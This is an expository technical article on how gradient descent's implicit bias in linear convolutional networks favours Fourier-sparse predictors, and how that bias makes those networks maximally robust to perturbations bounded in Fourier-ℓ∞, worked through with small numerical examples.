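# Frequency-domain implicit bias of convolutional networks and the adversarial perturbations it predicts

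## Linear classifiers, perturbation norms and frequencies

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, most often an image, that makes a classifier give a different answer. Which changes count as small depends on the norm used to measure them. Some norms allow a large change to a few pixels, some allow a faint change to every pixel, and others limit the strength of each frequency in the change. A classifier that withstands small changes under one norm may fail against small changes under another.

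Two classifiers can differ in which small perturbations fool them because of their architecture, the arrangement of layers and connections through which they compute an answer. This can happen even when both architectures can express exactly the same classifiers and are trained on the same images until neither makes a mistake. In *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias*, Faghri, Gowal and colleagues (2021) studied this effect in linear neural networks, whose layers only multiply and add. They showed that the architecture, the training algorithm and any explicit penalty on the weights each alter the perturbations that such a network resists. The explanation depends on the geometry of linear classifiers and on how training ends.

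### Linear classifiers and the size of a perturbation

A linear classifier for two classes, labelled +1 and −1, takes an input vector x with one entry per pixel. It multiplies each entry by a weight, adds up the products and sometimes a constant b, and outputs the sign of the total. The weights form a vector β, the linear predictor, and the total β·x + b is the score. Inputs with a score of zero make up the decision boundary. A training set is linearly separable if at least one linear classifier puts every example on the correct side of its boundary, in which case infinitely many do.

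A perturbation δ is adversarial at size ε if ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and the scores of x and x + δ have opposite signs. Here ‖·‖ is a norm, which measures the length of a vector. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. Under a small ℓ1 limit, the best attack on a linear classifier changes only one pixel or a few. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, so bounding it limits the total change. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute value of any entry, so a small ℓ∞ limit allows every pixel to change slightly.

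Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, worked out the ℓ∞ case. To lower the score as far as possible, the attacker moves every pixel by the full budget ε against the sign of its weight. The score then falls by ε‖β‖₁, which equals εmn for an image with n pixels and an average absolute weight of m. For fixed ε and m, this fall grows in proportion to n, so many imperceptible changes add up to a large one. Random noise of the same size changes the score far less, because its contributions cancel on average. They tested logistic regression, a linear classifier, on telling handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when each pixel could shift by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

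The quantity ‖β‖₁ in that calculation is an instance of a dual norm. Given any norm for perturbations, the dual norm of β is the largest inner product that β can have with a perturbation of size one:

$$\|\beta\|_* = \max\{\,|\beta\cdot\delta| \;:\; \|\delta\|\le 1\,\}$$

An attacker with budget ε can change the score by at most ε‖β‖\*, where ‖·‖\* is the dual of the norm used to measure the perturbation. The dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, the dual of ℓ1 is ℓ∞, and ℓ2 is its own dual. An input with score s therefore lies at distance |s|/‖β‖\* from the decision boundary. The margin of a classifier is the smallest such distance over the training set. A perturbation smaller than the margin cannot change the prediction on any training example, so the linear classifier with the largest margin in a given norm is also the maximally robust classifier in that norm.

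### Convolution and frequencies

A convolutional layer slides a list of weights, the filter, along the input and records a weighted sum at every position. In circular convolution the filter wraps round from the last entry to the first. For a filter a and an input x with n entries each, Bamieh (2018), in *Discovering Transforms*, gives the definition

$$(a \star x)_k = \sum_{l=0}^{n-1} a_{k-l}\,x_l ,$$

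where the indices count round a circle of n positions. Four entries are enough to see it work. Let x = (5, 1, 1, 1) and a = (0, 1, 0, 1). This filter replaces each entry by the sum of its two neighbours on the circle, so the output is (2, 6, 2, 6). Neural-network papers usually run through the filter in the opposite order, which makes no difference when the filter is symmetric, as it is here.

The discrete Fourier transform rewrites a vector as a sum of sampled waves. Its coefficients, in the scaling that preserves Euclidean length, are

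$$\hat{x}_k = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\sum_{l=0}^{n-1} x_l\, e^{-2\pi i kl/n}.$$

With four entries, x̂₀ is half the sum of the entries and measures the strength of the constant pattern. The coefficient x̂₂ is half the alternating sum x₀ − x₁ + x₂ − x₃ and measures the strength of the fastest pattern, which alternates at every step. Both x̂₁ and x̂₃ describe a single slow cycle round the circle. They are complex in general, and for a real vector they have the same magnitude. The vector x = (5, 1, 1, 1) has coefficients (4, 2, 2, 2), and both lists have squared length 28. The filter a = (0, 1, 0, 1) has coefficients (1, 0, −1, 0), so it is Fourier-sparse, meaning that few of its coefficients are nonzero.

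The output (2, 6, 2, 6) has coefficients (8, 0, −4, 0), twice the entrywise product of the filter's and the input's coefficients, (4, 0, −2, 0). The factor of two is √n for n = 4, and the same relation holds for every filter and input of any length. Bamieh derives it from shifts. Shifting a sampled wave by one position multiplies it by a fixed number. Circular convolution is a weighted sum of shifted copies of the input, so it also multiplies each wave by a single number, which is √n times the filter's coefficient at that frequency. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks*, divide every convolution by √n, which removes the factor. With this scaling, convolution in pixels is entrywise multiplication in frequencies, and a chain of convolutional layers multiplies its filters together one frequency at a time.

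The Fourier-ℓp norm of a vector is the ℓp norm of its Fourier coefficients, using absolute values where the coefficients are complex. A perturbation with a small Fourier-ℓ∞ norm may contain every frequency, but none strongly. Because the transform preserves lengths, the Fourier-ℓ2 norm equals the pixel-ℓ2 norm. It also preserves inner products, so the dual pairs are the same as for the pixel norms, and Fourier-ℓ1 is the dual of Fourier-ℓ∞.

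These norms can rank the same classifiers in opposite orders. Suppose the classifiers have no constant term b and the training set has only two examples, x = (2, 1, 1, 0) with label +1 and −x with label −1. Each classifier in the table below labels both examples correctly. Each entry is a margin, the score of x divided by the dual norm of β.

| Linear predictor β | Margin in ℓ1 | Margin in ℓ2 | Margin in ℓ∞ | Margin in Fourier-ℓ∞ |
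|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| (2, 1, 1, 0) | 3 | 2.45 | 1.5 | 1.36 |

The predictor (2, 0, 0, 0) depends on a single pixel and has four equal Fourier coefficients, (1, 1, 1, 1). The predictor (1, 1, 1, 1) depends equally on all pixels and has one active frequency, with coefficients (2, 0, 0, 0). An attacker who can change every pixel slightly needs twice the budget against the one-pixel predictor as against the one-frequency predictor, and the reverse holds for an attacker with a limit on each frequency. The two predictors have equal ℓ2 margins, and (2, 1, 1, 0) has a larger one. The best entry in each column is the largest margin any linear classifier can have on these two examples. The training data do not determine which row a training run will approach.

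### What gradient descent selects

Implicit bias is a training procedure's preference for some solutions among all that fit the data, without an explicit penalty expressing that preference. The standard procedure is gradient descent, which repeatedly computes how the loss (a measure of error on the training set) changes with each weight and takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. For classification, the usual choices are the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−ys)) for an example with label y and score s, and the exponential loss, e^(−ys). Neither reaches zero on separable data, and scaling up a β that separates the data always lowers the loss. Under gradient descent the weights therefore grow without limit, and only their direction can converge.

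Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, identified that direction. They considered a plain linear classifier without the constant b, and proved that after t steps the weights have the form

$$\beta(t) = \beta^{*}\log t + \rho(t),$$

where β\* is the shortest vector, in Euclidean length, that gives every training example a score of at least 1 on its correct side, and the remainder ρ(t) grows no faster than log log t. The direction of β(t) therefore converges to that of β\*, which is the separator with the largest ℓ2 margin. The theorem holds for every linearly separable data set and every starting point, provided the steps are small enough. Nothing in the loss mentions a norm or a margin.

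This happens because of the exponential in the loss. Once the weights are large, an example with score 20 contributes about 22,000 times less to the gradient than one with score 10. The examples closest to the boundary, the support vectors, soon account for almost the whole gradient. The accumulated steps therefore become a positive combination of the support vectors, which is the condition that characterises the ℓ2 maximum-margin separator. In the two-example training set, label times input equals (2, 1, 1, 0) for both examples, so every step of gradient descent adds a positive multiple of this vector to the weights. The starting point becomes negligible as the weights grow, and training approaches the solution in the third row of the table.

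The direction converges very slowly. On almost every data set, the gap between the current direction and its limit shrinks like 1/log t, so halving the gap requires squaring the number of steps. The loss falls faster, like 1/t. Soudry and colleagues tested the theory on two-dimensional data with a known maximum-margin separator. Gradient descent converged to it at the predicted logarithmic rate, with or without momentum (a common variant that carries over part of the previous step). They also trained a nonlinear convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Its error on held-out images fell from 12.4% at epoch 50 to 8.9% at epoch 4000, even though its training error was already 4% at epoch 50 and later reached zero. A margin that keeps growing slowly would produce this pattern, but their theorem does not cover such a network and they did not measure its margin.

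The result depends on the algorithm and the loss. When Soudry and colleagues stretched one axis of their two-dimensional data twentyfold, gradient descent still approached the ℓ2 maximum-margin separator. Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, had not done so after two million epochs. Faghri and colleagues point out that coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time, leads to the separator with the largest ℓ∞ margin. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2019) shows that gradient descent does not give the ℓ2 direction when the loss decays polynomially or more slowly.

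Architecture matters because gradient descent updates the weights of a network's layers, and β is the result of multiplying those layers out. Gunasekar and colleagues compared fully connected linear networks, in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer, with linear convolutional networks whose filters are as long as the input. Both can express every linear predictor and no other function. But a small step in the filter weights changes β differently from a small step in β itself, and over a long run this changes the limit. The fully connected networks still converge to the ℓ2 maximum-margin separator, at any depth. The convolutional networks tend towards predictors with few active frequencies, which on the two-example training set favours (1, 1, 1, 1) over (2, 1, 1, 0).

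### From proof to measurement

This argument needs a single vector β, a known way of building β from the trainable weights, and training that runs towards its limit. Linear networks with full-width filters meet all three conditions, and for them a theorem links the architecture to a bias and the bias to a kind of robustness. Bounded-width filters, which cover only a small part of the input, are harder to analyse. Gunasekar and colleagues' general theorem about the layer weights still applies, but in 2018 they left open what it implies for β. Proofs are still possible for linear networks with small filters, several channels or padding, for those built on rotations and reflections, and for those trained with squared loss or stopped after a finite time.

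Nonlinear networks have no single β. Soudry and colleagues could extend their theorem to networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, only if a single layer trains and no unit switches on or off after some point. Gunasekar and colleagues expected networks with nonlinear units, pooling and parallel filters to have a related frequency bias, but not exactly the same one. The usual substitute for β is the input gradient, the derivative of the network's output with respect to its input, which treats the network as linear near one image. This approximation can be poor along adversarial directions. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that images and their adversarial versions lay in different linear regions of deep networks, and that the networks were more nonlinear along the adversarial direction than along a random one.

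Researchers therefore look for the bias in small networks on CIFAR-10 and in deep image classifiers by experiment. They inspect input gradients, attack trained networks with perturbations limited in pixels or in frequencies, and alter the frequency content of the training images or the networks. Spectral bias is a separate tendency of networks to learn first the parts of a function that vary slowly with the input. Frequency in that sense describes how rapidly a network's output varies as the input changes, whereas the frequencies in β are those of patterns across the pixels of an image.

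## A linear convolutional network with filters as wide as the input

The convolutional network that Gunasekar and colleagues analysed differs from an ordinary linear classifier only in how its weights combine. For an input x with n pixels, the network has L layers, and layer l holds a vector w_l of n weights. The first L − 1 layers are circular convolutions with full-width filters. The last layer is fully connected and produces a single score:

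$$h_0=x,\qquad h_l[k]=\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_{j=0}^{n-1}w_l[j]\,h_{l-1}[(k+j)\bmod n],\qquad \text{score}=w_L\cdot h_{L-1}.$$

No layer is nonlinear, so the score equals β·x for some linear predictor β. The network can represent any β. If each convolutional filter has √n as its first entry and zeros elsewhere, each convolution copies its input unchanged, and setting w_L = β gives the desired predictor. The network's loss can therefore fall as low as a plain linear model's, although gradient descent adjusts Ln weights instead of n.

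### The limit of training at each depth

The theorems describe the direction in which β grows. In each theorem, that direction comes from the problem of making some measure of β's size small while keeping every training example's score on the correct side of zero by at least 1. If the measure is a norm, the smallest such β separates the classes with the largest margin in the dual norm.

For a fully connected linear network the measure is ‖β‖₂ at every depth (Theorem 1), which gives the ℓ2 maximum-margin separator. The measure is independent of depth only because the network has a single output. With several outputs β becomes a matrix, and Gunasekar and colleagues point out that, in earlier results on matrix problems, a one-layer network is biased toward a small Frobenius norm (the Euclidean length of all the entries) and a two-layer network toward a small nuclear norm (the sum of the singular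 values).

For a two-layer convolutional network, with one convolution and one fully connected layer, the limit is the direction of the solution to

$$\min_\beta\ \|\hat\beta\|_1\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\,\beta\cdot x_i\ge 1\ \text{ for every training example } i,$$

where ‖β̂‖₁ adds up the magnitudes of the Fourier coefficients (Theorem 2). Minimising an ℓ1 norm tends to set many coefficients to exactly zero. In the two-example training set, the Fourier coefficients of x = (2, 1, 1, 0) have magnitudes 2, 0.71, 1 and 0.71, so a predictor earns the most score per unit of coefficient by using the constant pattern alone. The solution is β = (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼), with a single active frequency.

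For a convolutional network with L layers, the measure becomes

$$\|\hat\beta\|_{2/L}=\Big(\sum_k|\hat\beta_k|^{2/L}\Big)^{L/2}.$$

When L is greater than 2, the exponent 2/L is below 1, so the expression violates the triangle inequality. It is therefore no longer a norm, and minimising it is no longer a convex problem. For these depths, Gunasekar and colleagues proved only that the limit is a first-order stationary point (Theorem 2a), a predictor that no small permitted change improves to first order. Such a point is not necessarily the best solution.

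Yun, Krishnan and Mobahi (2020), in *A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks*, plotted the paths of small networks that began with identical β. The paths of the fully connected and convolutional networks diverged.

### The conditions

The theorems hold under these conditions:

- The training loss tends to zero.
- The weights converge in direction, and the limiting predictor classifies every training example correctly with a positive margin.
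- The gradient of the loss with respect to β converges in direction.
- For convolutional networks, the phase of each Fourier coefficient of β converges. The phase is the angle of a complex number, and it records where the crests of a wave fall.
- The data set is linearly separable, and the data and the starting weights lie outside some exceptional sets of zero volume.
- The loss is exponential, and the step sizes are bounded. For convolutional networks they must also be small relative to how sharply the loss curves at the current weights.

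The phase condition must be assumed separately only at frequencies that vanish in the limit, because elsewhere it follows from the convergence of the weights. Gunasekar and colleagues expected their results to extend to the logistic loss, which behaves like the exponential loss when scores are large. They assumed that training succeeds in order to study which solution it reaches. This is a mild assumption for linear networks, since other researchers had shown that, with enough weights, every local minimum of the loss is a global one.

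### One chain of weights for each frequency

The proof moves the whole network into Fourier coordinates, where convolution is entrywise multiplication. Multiplying out all the layers gives

$$\hat\beta_k=\hat w_{1,k}\,\hat w_{2,k}\cdots\hat w_{L,k}\qquad\text{for every frequency } k.$$

Neural networks apply filters by cross-correlation, which would put complex conjugates on these factors, but the inner product in the last layer cancels them. Faghri (2022), in *Training Efficiency and Robustness in Deep Learning*, avoids the conjugates by using the signal-processing definition of convolution. This operation is associative, so β is the convolution of all the weight vectors.

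In these coordinates the convolutional network is a linear diagonal network, one in which every layer multiplies each entry of its input by a separate weight and never mixes entries. Its input is x̂ and its weights are complex numbers. An equivalent formula alone would not settle how the network trains, because gradient descent usually takes a different path when the variables change. The discrete Fourier transform is an exception, since in this scaling it preserves lengths and angles. Gunasekar and colleagues verified that transforming each gradient step on the filters gives exactly the step that the diagonal network would take:

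$$\Delta\hat w_{l,k}=\eta\,\hat z_k\prod_{m\neq l}\overline{\hat w_{m,k}}.$$

Here η is the step size, ẑ is the transform of the negative gradient of the loss with respect to β, and the bar marks a complex conjugate. The weights at one frequency affect the weights at another only through ẑ.

The bias arises from this update. Suppose all L weights at frequency k are equal and positive. One small step then changes β̂_k by about Lηẑ_k times β̂_k raised to the power 2 − 2/L. In a plain linear model the change is ηẑ_k, whatever the current size of β̂_k. With two layers the change is proportional to β̂_k, so strong frequencies grow faster than weak ones. Adding layers raises the exponent towards 2, which increases this advantage.

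### Small weights

Gunasekar and colleagues derived the limit from a more general theorem about weights (Theorem 4). It applies whenever scaling all the weights by a factor c scales β by a fixed power of c. A network with this property is homogeneous, and for L-layer linear networks the power is L. Under the convergence conditions above, the weights approach the direction of a first-order stationary point of

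$$\min_w\ \|w\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\,\beta(w)\cdot x_i\ge 1\ \text{ for every } i,$$

where w collects the weights of all the layers. Training thus tends towards small total weight.

The proof tracks the gradient steps late in training. As in a plain linear model, the gradient with respect to β settles into the direction z = Σαᵢyᵢxᵢ, where the coefficients αᵢ are non-negative and are zero for all examples except the support vectors. By the chain rule, each step in the weights is proportional to z multiplied by the matrix of derivatives of β with respect to the weights. Once the weights have settled into a direction, homogeneity fixes the direction of that matrix too, so all late steps point the same way. Because the weights grow without limit, these steps eventually outweigh the starting point. The limiting weights must therefore be a multiple of the derivative matrix times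 z, which is the stationarity condition of the small-weights problem.

Without homogeneity, the problem's solution could point in a different direction if scores had to be at least 2 instead of at least 1, and there would be no reason to prefer either threshold.

### Representation cost

The small-weights problem becomes a statement about β through the representation cost, the smallest sum of squared weights with which the architecture can express a given predictor. For two layers the calculation is short. At frequency k the network must choose two complex numbers a and b whose product is β̂_k. Since (|a| − |b|)² cannot be negative,

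$$|a|^2+|b|^2\ \ge\ 2|a||b|\ =\ 2|\hat\beta_k|,$$

with equality when |a| = |b|. The transform preserves length, so adding up the frequencies gives the total squared weight of the two layers. The cheapest way to express β therefore costs 2‖β̂‖₁. Real filters can reach this bound. One layer takes the square root of |β̂_k| at every frequency, and the other takes the same magnitude together with the phase of β̂_k.

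The same reasoning works at any depth. If L positive numbers have a fixed product, their sum is smallest when they are equal, so each layer should carry the squared magnitude |β̂_k|^(2/L). The costs for the two architectures are

$$\text{convolutional: } L\sum_k|\hat\beta_k|^{2/L},\qquad\text{fully connected: } L\,\|\beta\|_2^{2/L}.$$

The fully connected cost increases with ‖β‖₂, so the ℓ2 maximum-margin separator has the lowest cost at every depth. But the ranking of predictors by convolutional cost changes with depth. The table applies these formulas to four predictors for the two-example training set, each scaled to give x a score of 1.

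| Linear predictor β | Active frequencies | Fully connected, 2 layers | Convolutional, 2 layers | Convolutional, 3 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼) | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.89 |
| (⅓, ⅙, ⅙, 0) | 4 | 0.82 | 1.47 | 3.79 |
| (½, 0, 0, 0) | 4 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 4.76 |
| (½, −½, ½, −½) | 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |

The ℓ2 separator (⅓, ⅙, ⅙, 0) requires the smallest weight norm in the fully connected network, and the constant pattern requires the smallest in both convolutional networks. With three convolutional layers, even the alternating pattern in the last row requires a smaller norm than the ℓ2 separator. The alternating pattern matches the data poorly, so it needs a coefficient twice as large as the constant pattern's, but it uses only one frequency.

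Greater depth strengthens the preference for sparsity because the penalty on a large coefficient, |β̂_k|^(2/L), rises more slowly with its size. With two layers, splitting one coefficient of size 1 into two halves at different frequencies leaves the sum of |β̂_k|^(2/L) unchanged. The same split raises the sum by 26% with three layers and by 74% with ten. As L grows, |β̂_k|^(2/L) approaches 1 for every non-zero coefficient, so the sum approaches the number of active frequencies.

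### Why two layers determine the predictor and three do not

Minimising over weights and minimising over predictors have the same best solutions but can have different stationary points. Suppose both weights of a two-layer network are zero at some frequency k. Changing either weight alone leaves β̂_k at zero, so using that frequency has no first-order benefit in the small-weights problem. Increasing β̂_k directly might still lower ‖β̂‖₁ by letting other coefficients shrink. The general theorem about weights therefore does not imply that β is optimal, and Gunasekar and colleagues had to prove optimality separately for two-layer convolutional networks.

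At a solution of the ℓ1 problem, the gradient coefficient ẑ_k must, after rescaling, have magnitude 1 and the same phase as β̂_k wherever β̂_k is non-zero, and magnitude at most 1 wherever β̂_k is zero. The first condition follows from the small-weights problem, but the second does not.

The proof of the condition at inactive frequencies tracks a combination of the two weights at each frequency. Late in training, each step multiplies this combination by 1 plus a term proportional to |ẑ_k|. If an inactive frequency had a larger |ẑ_k| than an active one, the ratio of its weights to the active ones would grow without bound, so it could not be inactive in the limit. This argument fails if a frequency starts with zero weight, which is why the theorem excludes some starting points. Since the ℓ1 problem is convex, a predictor that meets both conditions is a global minimum.

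With three or more layers, the condition at inactive frequencies disappears. The slope of |β̂_k|^(2/L) at zero is infinite, so activating a new frequency always initially adds more penalty than benefit, however useful the frequency would be at full strength. Every separator with a single active frequency is therefore a stationary point, including both the constant and the alternating pattern in the two-example training set.

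The starting weights can determine which of the two patterns dominates. Suppose that every layer starts with coefficient 0.1 at the constant pattern and 0.3 at the alternating pattern, that the other coefficients start near zero, and that the steps are very small. With two layers, each coefficient grows exponentially, and the exponent for the constant pattern is twice as large because x contains twice as much of it. The constant pattern therefore eventually dominates, however far behind it starts. With three layers, each coefficient grows at a rate proportional to its square. The alternating coefficient diverges when the constant one has only reached 0.3, so the network converges in direction to (1, −1, 1, −1). Depth makes the limit sparser in this example, but the data alone no longer determine which frequency remains.

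These limits describe infinitely long training runs. Faghri trained a two-layer linear convolutional network on synthetic separable data with more input dimensions than examples, and compared it with the optimum computed by a standard solver. The network came close, but a small gap in robustness remained, measured in the theorem's norm. Faghri expected the gap to close with more training. Gunasekar and colleagues did not calculate how fast β approaches its limit, and their theorems do not cover a run that stops early.

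### Convergence without assuming it

Later work proved the most restrictive assumptions. In *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, Lyu and Li (2019) studied all homogeneous networks, including convolutional networks with ReLU units and no constant terms. They divided the lowest score on the training set by the size of the weights raised to the appropriate power, which gives a normalised margin that does not change when the weights are rescaled. Once the loss falls below a threshold, a smoothed version of this margin increases for the rest of training and converges to its value at a stationary point of the small-weights problem. Lyu and Li therefore suggested that training for longer might make a network more robust.

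They still assumed that the weights converge in direction, which Ji and Telgarsky (2020) proved in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*. The combined theorem concerns gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. It requires only that the total loss falls below 1 at some moment. With the exponential loss, this means that every training example is correctly classified at that moment, because a misclassified example would contribute at least 1. From then on the loss tends to zero, the weights grow without limit, and their direction converges to a stationary point.

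For fully connected linear networks, Ji and Telgarsky also recovered the ℓ2 maximum-margin limit without assuming convergence. They showed that each layer's weight matrix approaches rank one and aligns with those of adjacent layers, so the network concentrates on a single direction of the input. For convolutional networks, the combined theorem describes the weights but not the predictor. It shows that the weights reach a stationary point of the small-weights problem, but such a point can give a frequency zero weight even when using that frequency would be better.

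### Limits that are not optimal

Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021) showed in *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* that these stationary points are always global optima for fully connected linear networks of any depth. For diagonal networks, they may not even be local optima, meaning that an arbitrarily small change to the weights would satisfy the same constraints with a smaller sum of squared weights.

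Their two-layer counterexample has one training example, (1, 2) with label +1, and both layers start at (1, 0). The second entry is zero in both layers, so its gradient is always zero and it stays at zero. Gradient flow therefore uses only the first entry, although the second would give twice the score for the same weight. The example carries over exactly to a convolutional network with two-pixel inputs, whose two Fourier coefficients are both real. An equivalent training example is the image (3, −1), whose pixel difference is twice its pixel sum. If both layers start as constant vectors, they stay constant, and the network never uses the alternating pattern, which would separate the data with the same margin using half the coefficient.

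That starting point has a coefficient of exactly zero, so the theorem for two-layer convolutional networks excludes it. Vardi and colleagues proved that, for two-layer linear networks without shared weights, the limit is a global optimum if every hidden unit has non-zero incoming weights there. They argued that this covers most practical cases, since gradient descent often ends without dead units. In a diagonal network, however, a hidden unit with zero weight is an inactive entry of the predictor, so their condition excludes every sparse limit. Sparse limits are the ones of most interest in the convolutional setting. Gunasekar and colleagues' argument about growth ratios covers them, under its convergence assumptions.

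With three or more layers, diagonal networks can fail to reach a local optimum even when no weight vanishes. In one counterexample, the single training example is (1, 1) and every layer starts at (1, 1). The two entries stay tied, so the limit uses both equally, although using one alone would need less total weight. The corresponding three-layer convolutional network receives the two-pixel image (1, 0) and ends with both frequencies active. A predictor can therefore be a stationary point of ‖β̂‖_(2/L) without being sparse. The example depends on an exact tie, because with three or more layers any initial advantage compounds until one entry dominates. Vardi and colleagues say that most of their counterexamples use particular starting points, and that they did not estimate how likely random initialisation is to produce them.

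One guarantee still holds for all linear networks in the study, including those with shared weights. At the limit, each layer is the smallest possible given the other layers, so any improvement has to change at least two layers at once. With the image (3, −1), for example, adding the alternating pattern to one layer doesn't change the score while the other layer lacks it.

Weight sharing causes a separate problem when filters cover only part of the input. Their example is a four-pixel image made of two patches, (4, 0.71) and (−4, 0.71), with one two-pixel filter that starts at (0, 1) and two equal output weights. The large entries cancel each other in the gradient, so the filter never learns to use them. The limit is again not a local optimum, but this time no unit is inactive.

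ReLU networks fare worse, and their failure does not require a special initialisation. Vardi and colleagues trained a fully connected network with two hidden ReLU units on the examples (1, ¼) and (−1, ¼), both labelled +1. With a fixed positive probability under standard random initialisation, one unit responds to both examples and the other to neither. The inactive unit receives no gradient, so it stays inactive. The remaining unit fits both examples with a sum of squared weights of 8, but a network that assigned one unit to each example would need only about 3.9. The ratio between these sums can be made arbitrarily large by choosing examples that point in nearly opposite directions. A proof that training approaches a stationary point therefore gives little information about the margin of a ReLU network.

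### Other networks and other optimisers

Most practical networks have bias terms in their hidden layers, which break homogeneity. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2025) extends the analysis to non-homogeneous networks by comparing each one with a homogeneous counterpart. It proves that the counterpart's normalised margin stays above a positive bound late in training. The weights then approximately satisfy the stationarity conditions, with an error term that has the counterpart's lowest score in its denominator.

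*The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) studies two optimisers other than gradient descent and defines the margin for a general norm on the weights. Its conclusions again concern stationary points, which the paper describes as meeting only local conditions. Changing the norm on the weights strongly affects the frequency bias. The reduction to a diagonal network works because gradient descent takes the same path in pixel and Fourier coordinates. Adam's path depends on the coordinates because it uses a separate step size for each weight, so the proof for full-width filters does not apply to a convolutional network trained with Adam.

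## Which perturbations that network resists and which it does not

Gradient descent on the two-layer convolutional network approaches the separator β with the smallest Fourier-ℓ1 norm. This affects robustness because the norm of β determines the size of the smallest perturbation that fools the classifier, measured in the dual norm.

### The smallest successful perturbation

For an image x that a linear classifier labels correctly, the distance to the decision boundary is also the size of the smallest successful perturbation,

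$$\varepsilon(x)=\frac{|\beta\cdot x+b|}{\|\beta\|_*},$$

and a slightly longer step in the best direction changes the answer. Multiplying β and b by the same positive number leaves ε(x) unchanged, so it is enough to know the direction in which training sends β.

The best direction depends on the norm. A pixel-ℓ∞ attacker shifts every pixel, and a pixel-ℓ1 attacker needs only the pixel with the largest weight. Under the other limits, the best perturbation takes these forms:

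- Under an ℓ2 limit, it is a negative multiple of β.
- Under a Fourier-ℓ∞ limit, it contains every active frequency of β at equal strength, with crests where β has troughs.
- Under a Fourier-ℓ1 limit, it is a single wave at β's strongest frequency.

The values of ε(x) in several norms together form the classifier's robustness profile.

### Robustness, margin and norm

In a training set, the image closest to the boundary sets the limit. Faghri and colleagues take their definition of a maximally robust classifier from the textbook *Robust Optimization* by Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski (2009). It is the classifier that achieves the largest ε for which

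$$y_i\,(\beta\cdot(x_i+\delta)+b)>0\quad\text{for every example } i \text{ and every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\|\le\varepsilon .$$

A lemma from the same book shows that, for linear classifiers and separable data, this problem has the same solutions as the maximum-margin problem and a minimum-norm problem, up to the scale of β. It matches the maximum-margin problem because the largest admissible ε is the margin. Rescaling β and b so that the smallest yᵢ(β·xᵢ + b) equals 1 makes the margin 1/‖β‖\*, so maximising the margin means minimising ‖β‖\* while keeping every yᵢ(β·xᵢ + b) at 1 or more.

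The theorems on implicit bias describe the limit of training as the separator that is smallest in some norm. That separator is also the classifier most robust to perturbations measured in the dual norm. For fully connected linear networks, both norms are ℓ2.

The lemma allows a constant term b, but the convolutional network has none. Faghri and colleagues suggest either appending a constant entry to every input or subtracting the mean from the data. Subtracting the mean is simpler here because an appended entry would take part in the convolution.

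### Bounded Fourier coefficients

Training the two-layer convolutional network makes the Fourier-ℓ1 norm small. This norm is the dual of Fourier-ℓ∞, so an attacker with Fourier-ℓ∞ budget ε can lower the score by ε‖β̂‖₁. The attacker can do this with real pixel values because, for a real β, the coefficients at k and n − k are complex conjugates, and the best perturbation has the same symmetry.

Combining this duality with the lemma gives Corollary 2 of Faghri and colleagues. For almost all linearly separable data sets, and under the convergence conditions of Gunasekar and colleagues, gradient descent on a two-layer linear convolutional network converges in direction to a classifier that is maximally robust to Fourier-ℓ∞ perturbations, meaning that no linear classifier can classify the whole training set correctly under larger perturbations of this kind. Training uses only the original examples,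 so this robustness requires no extra computation per step.

The corollary applies equally to low and high frequencies. An attacker may perturb all of them at once, each up to strength ε. The data determine which frequencies β uses.

### One image and three predictors

A training set of one four-pixel image can show the gains and losses. Let x = (5, 3, 1, 3) with label +1. Its Fourier coefficients are (6, 2, 0, 2), so it has a strong constant pattern, a weaker slow cycle and no alternating pattern. Three predictors with no constant term give x a score of exactly 1, each as small as possible in a different norm.

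The predictor with the smallest Fourier-ℓ1 norm uses only the constant pattern, because that pattern contributes 6 units of score per unit of coefficient and the slow cycle only 2. Its Fourier coefficients are (1/6, 0, 0, 0), which gives β = (1, 1, 1, 1)/12. The two-layer convolutional network approaches this predictor. The predictor with the smallest ℓ2 norm is x/44, since the squared length of x is 44, and the fully connected network approaches it. The predictor with the smallest pixel-ℓ1 norm puts all its weight on the brightest pixel, β = (1/5, 0, 0, 0), and has four Fourier coefficients of 1/10. Coordinate descent on a plain linear model would lead to this predictor.

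Each entry in the table is the size of the smallest successful perturbation of x, which is 1 divided by the dual norm of β.

| Predictor | Fourier-ℓ∞ | Fourier-ℓ1 | Pixel-ℓ1 | ℓ2 | Pixel-ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier-ℓ1 solution, (1, 1, 1, 1)/12 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| ℓ2 solution, x/44 | 4.4 | 7.33 | 8.8 | 6.63 | 3.67 |
| Pixel-ℓ1 solution, (1/5, 0, 0, 0) | 2.5 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Largest possible | 6 | 10 | 12 | 6.63 | 5 |

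The last row is the size of x itself in each norm. Subtracting x from itself leaves a blank image, which any classifier without a constant term scores as zero, so no such classifier can resist all larger perturbations.

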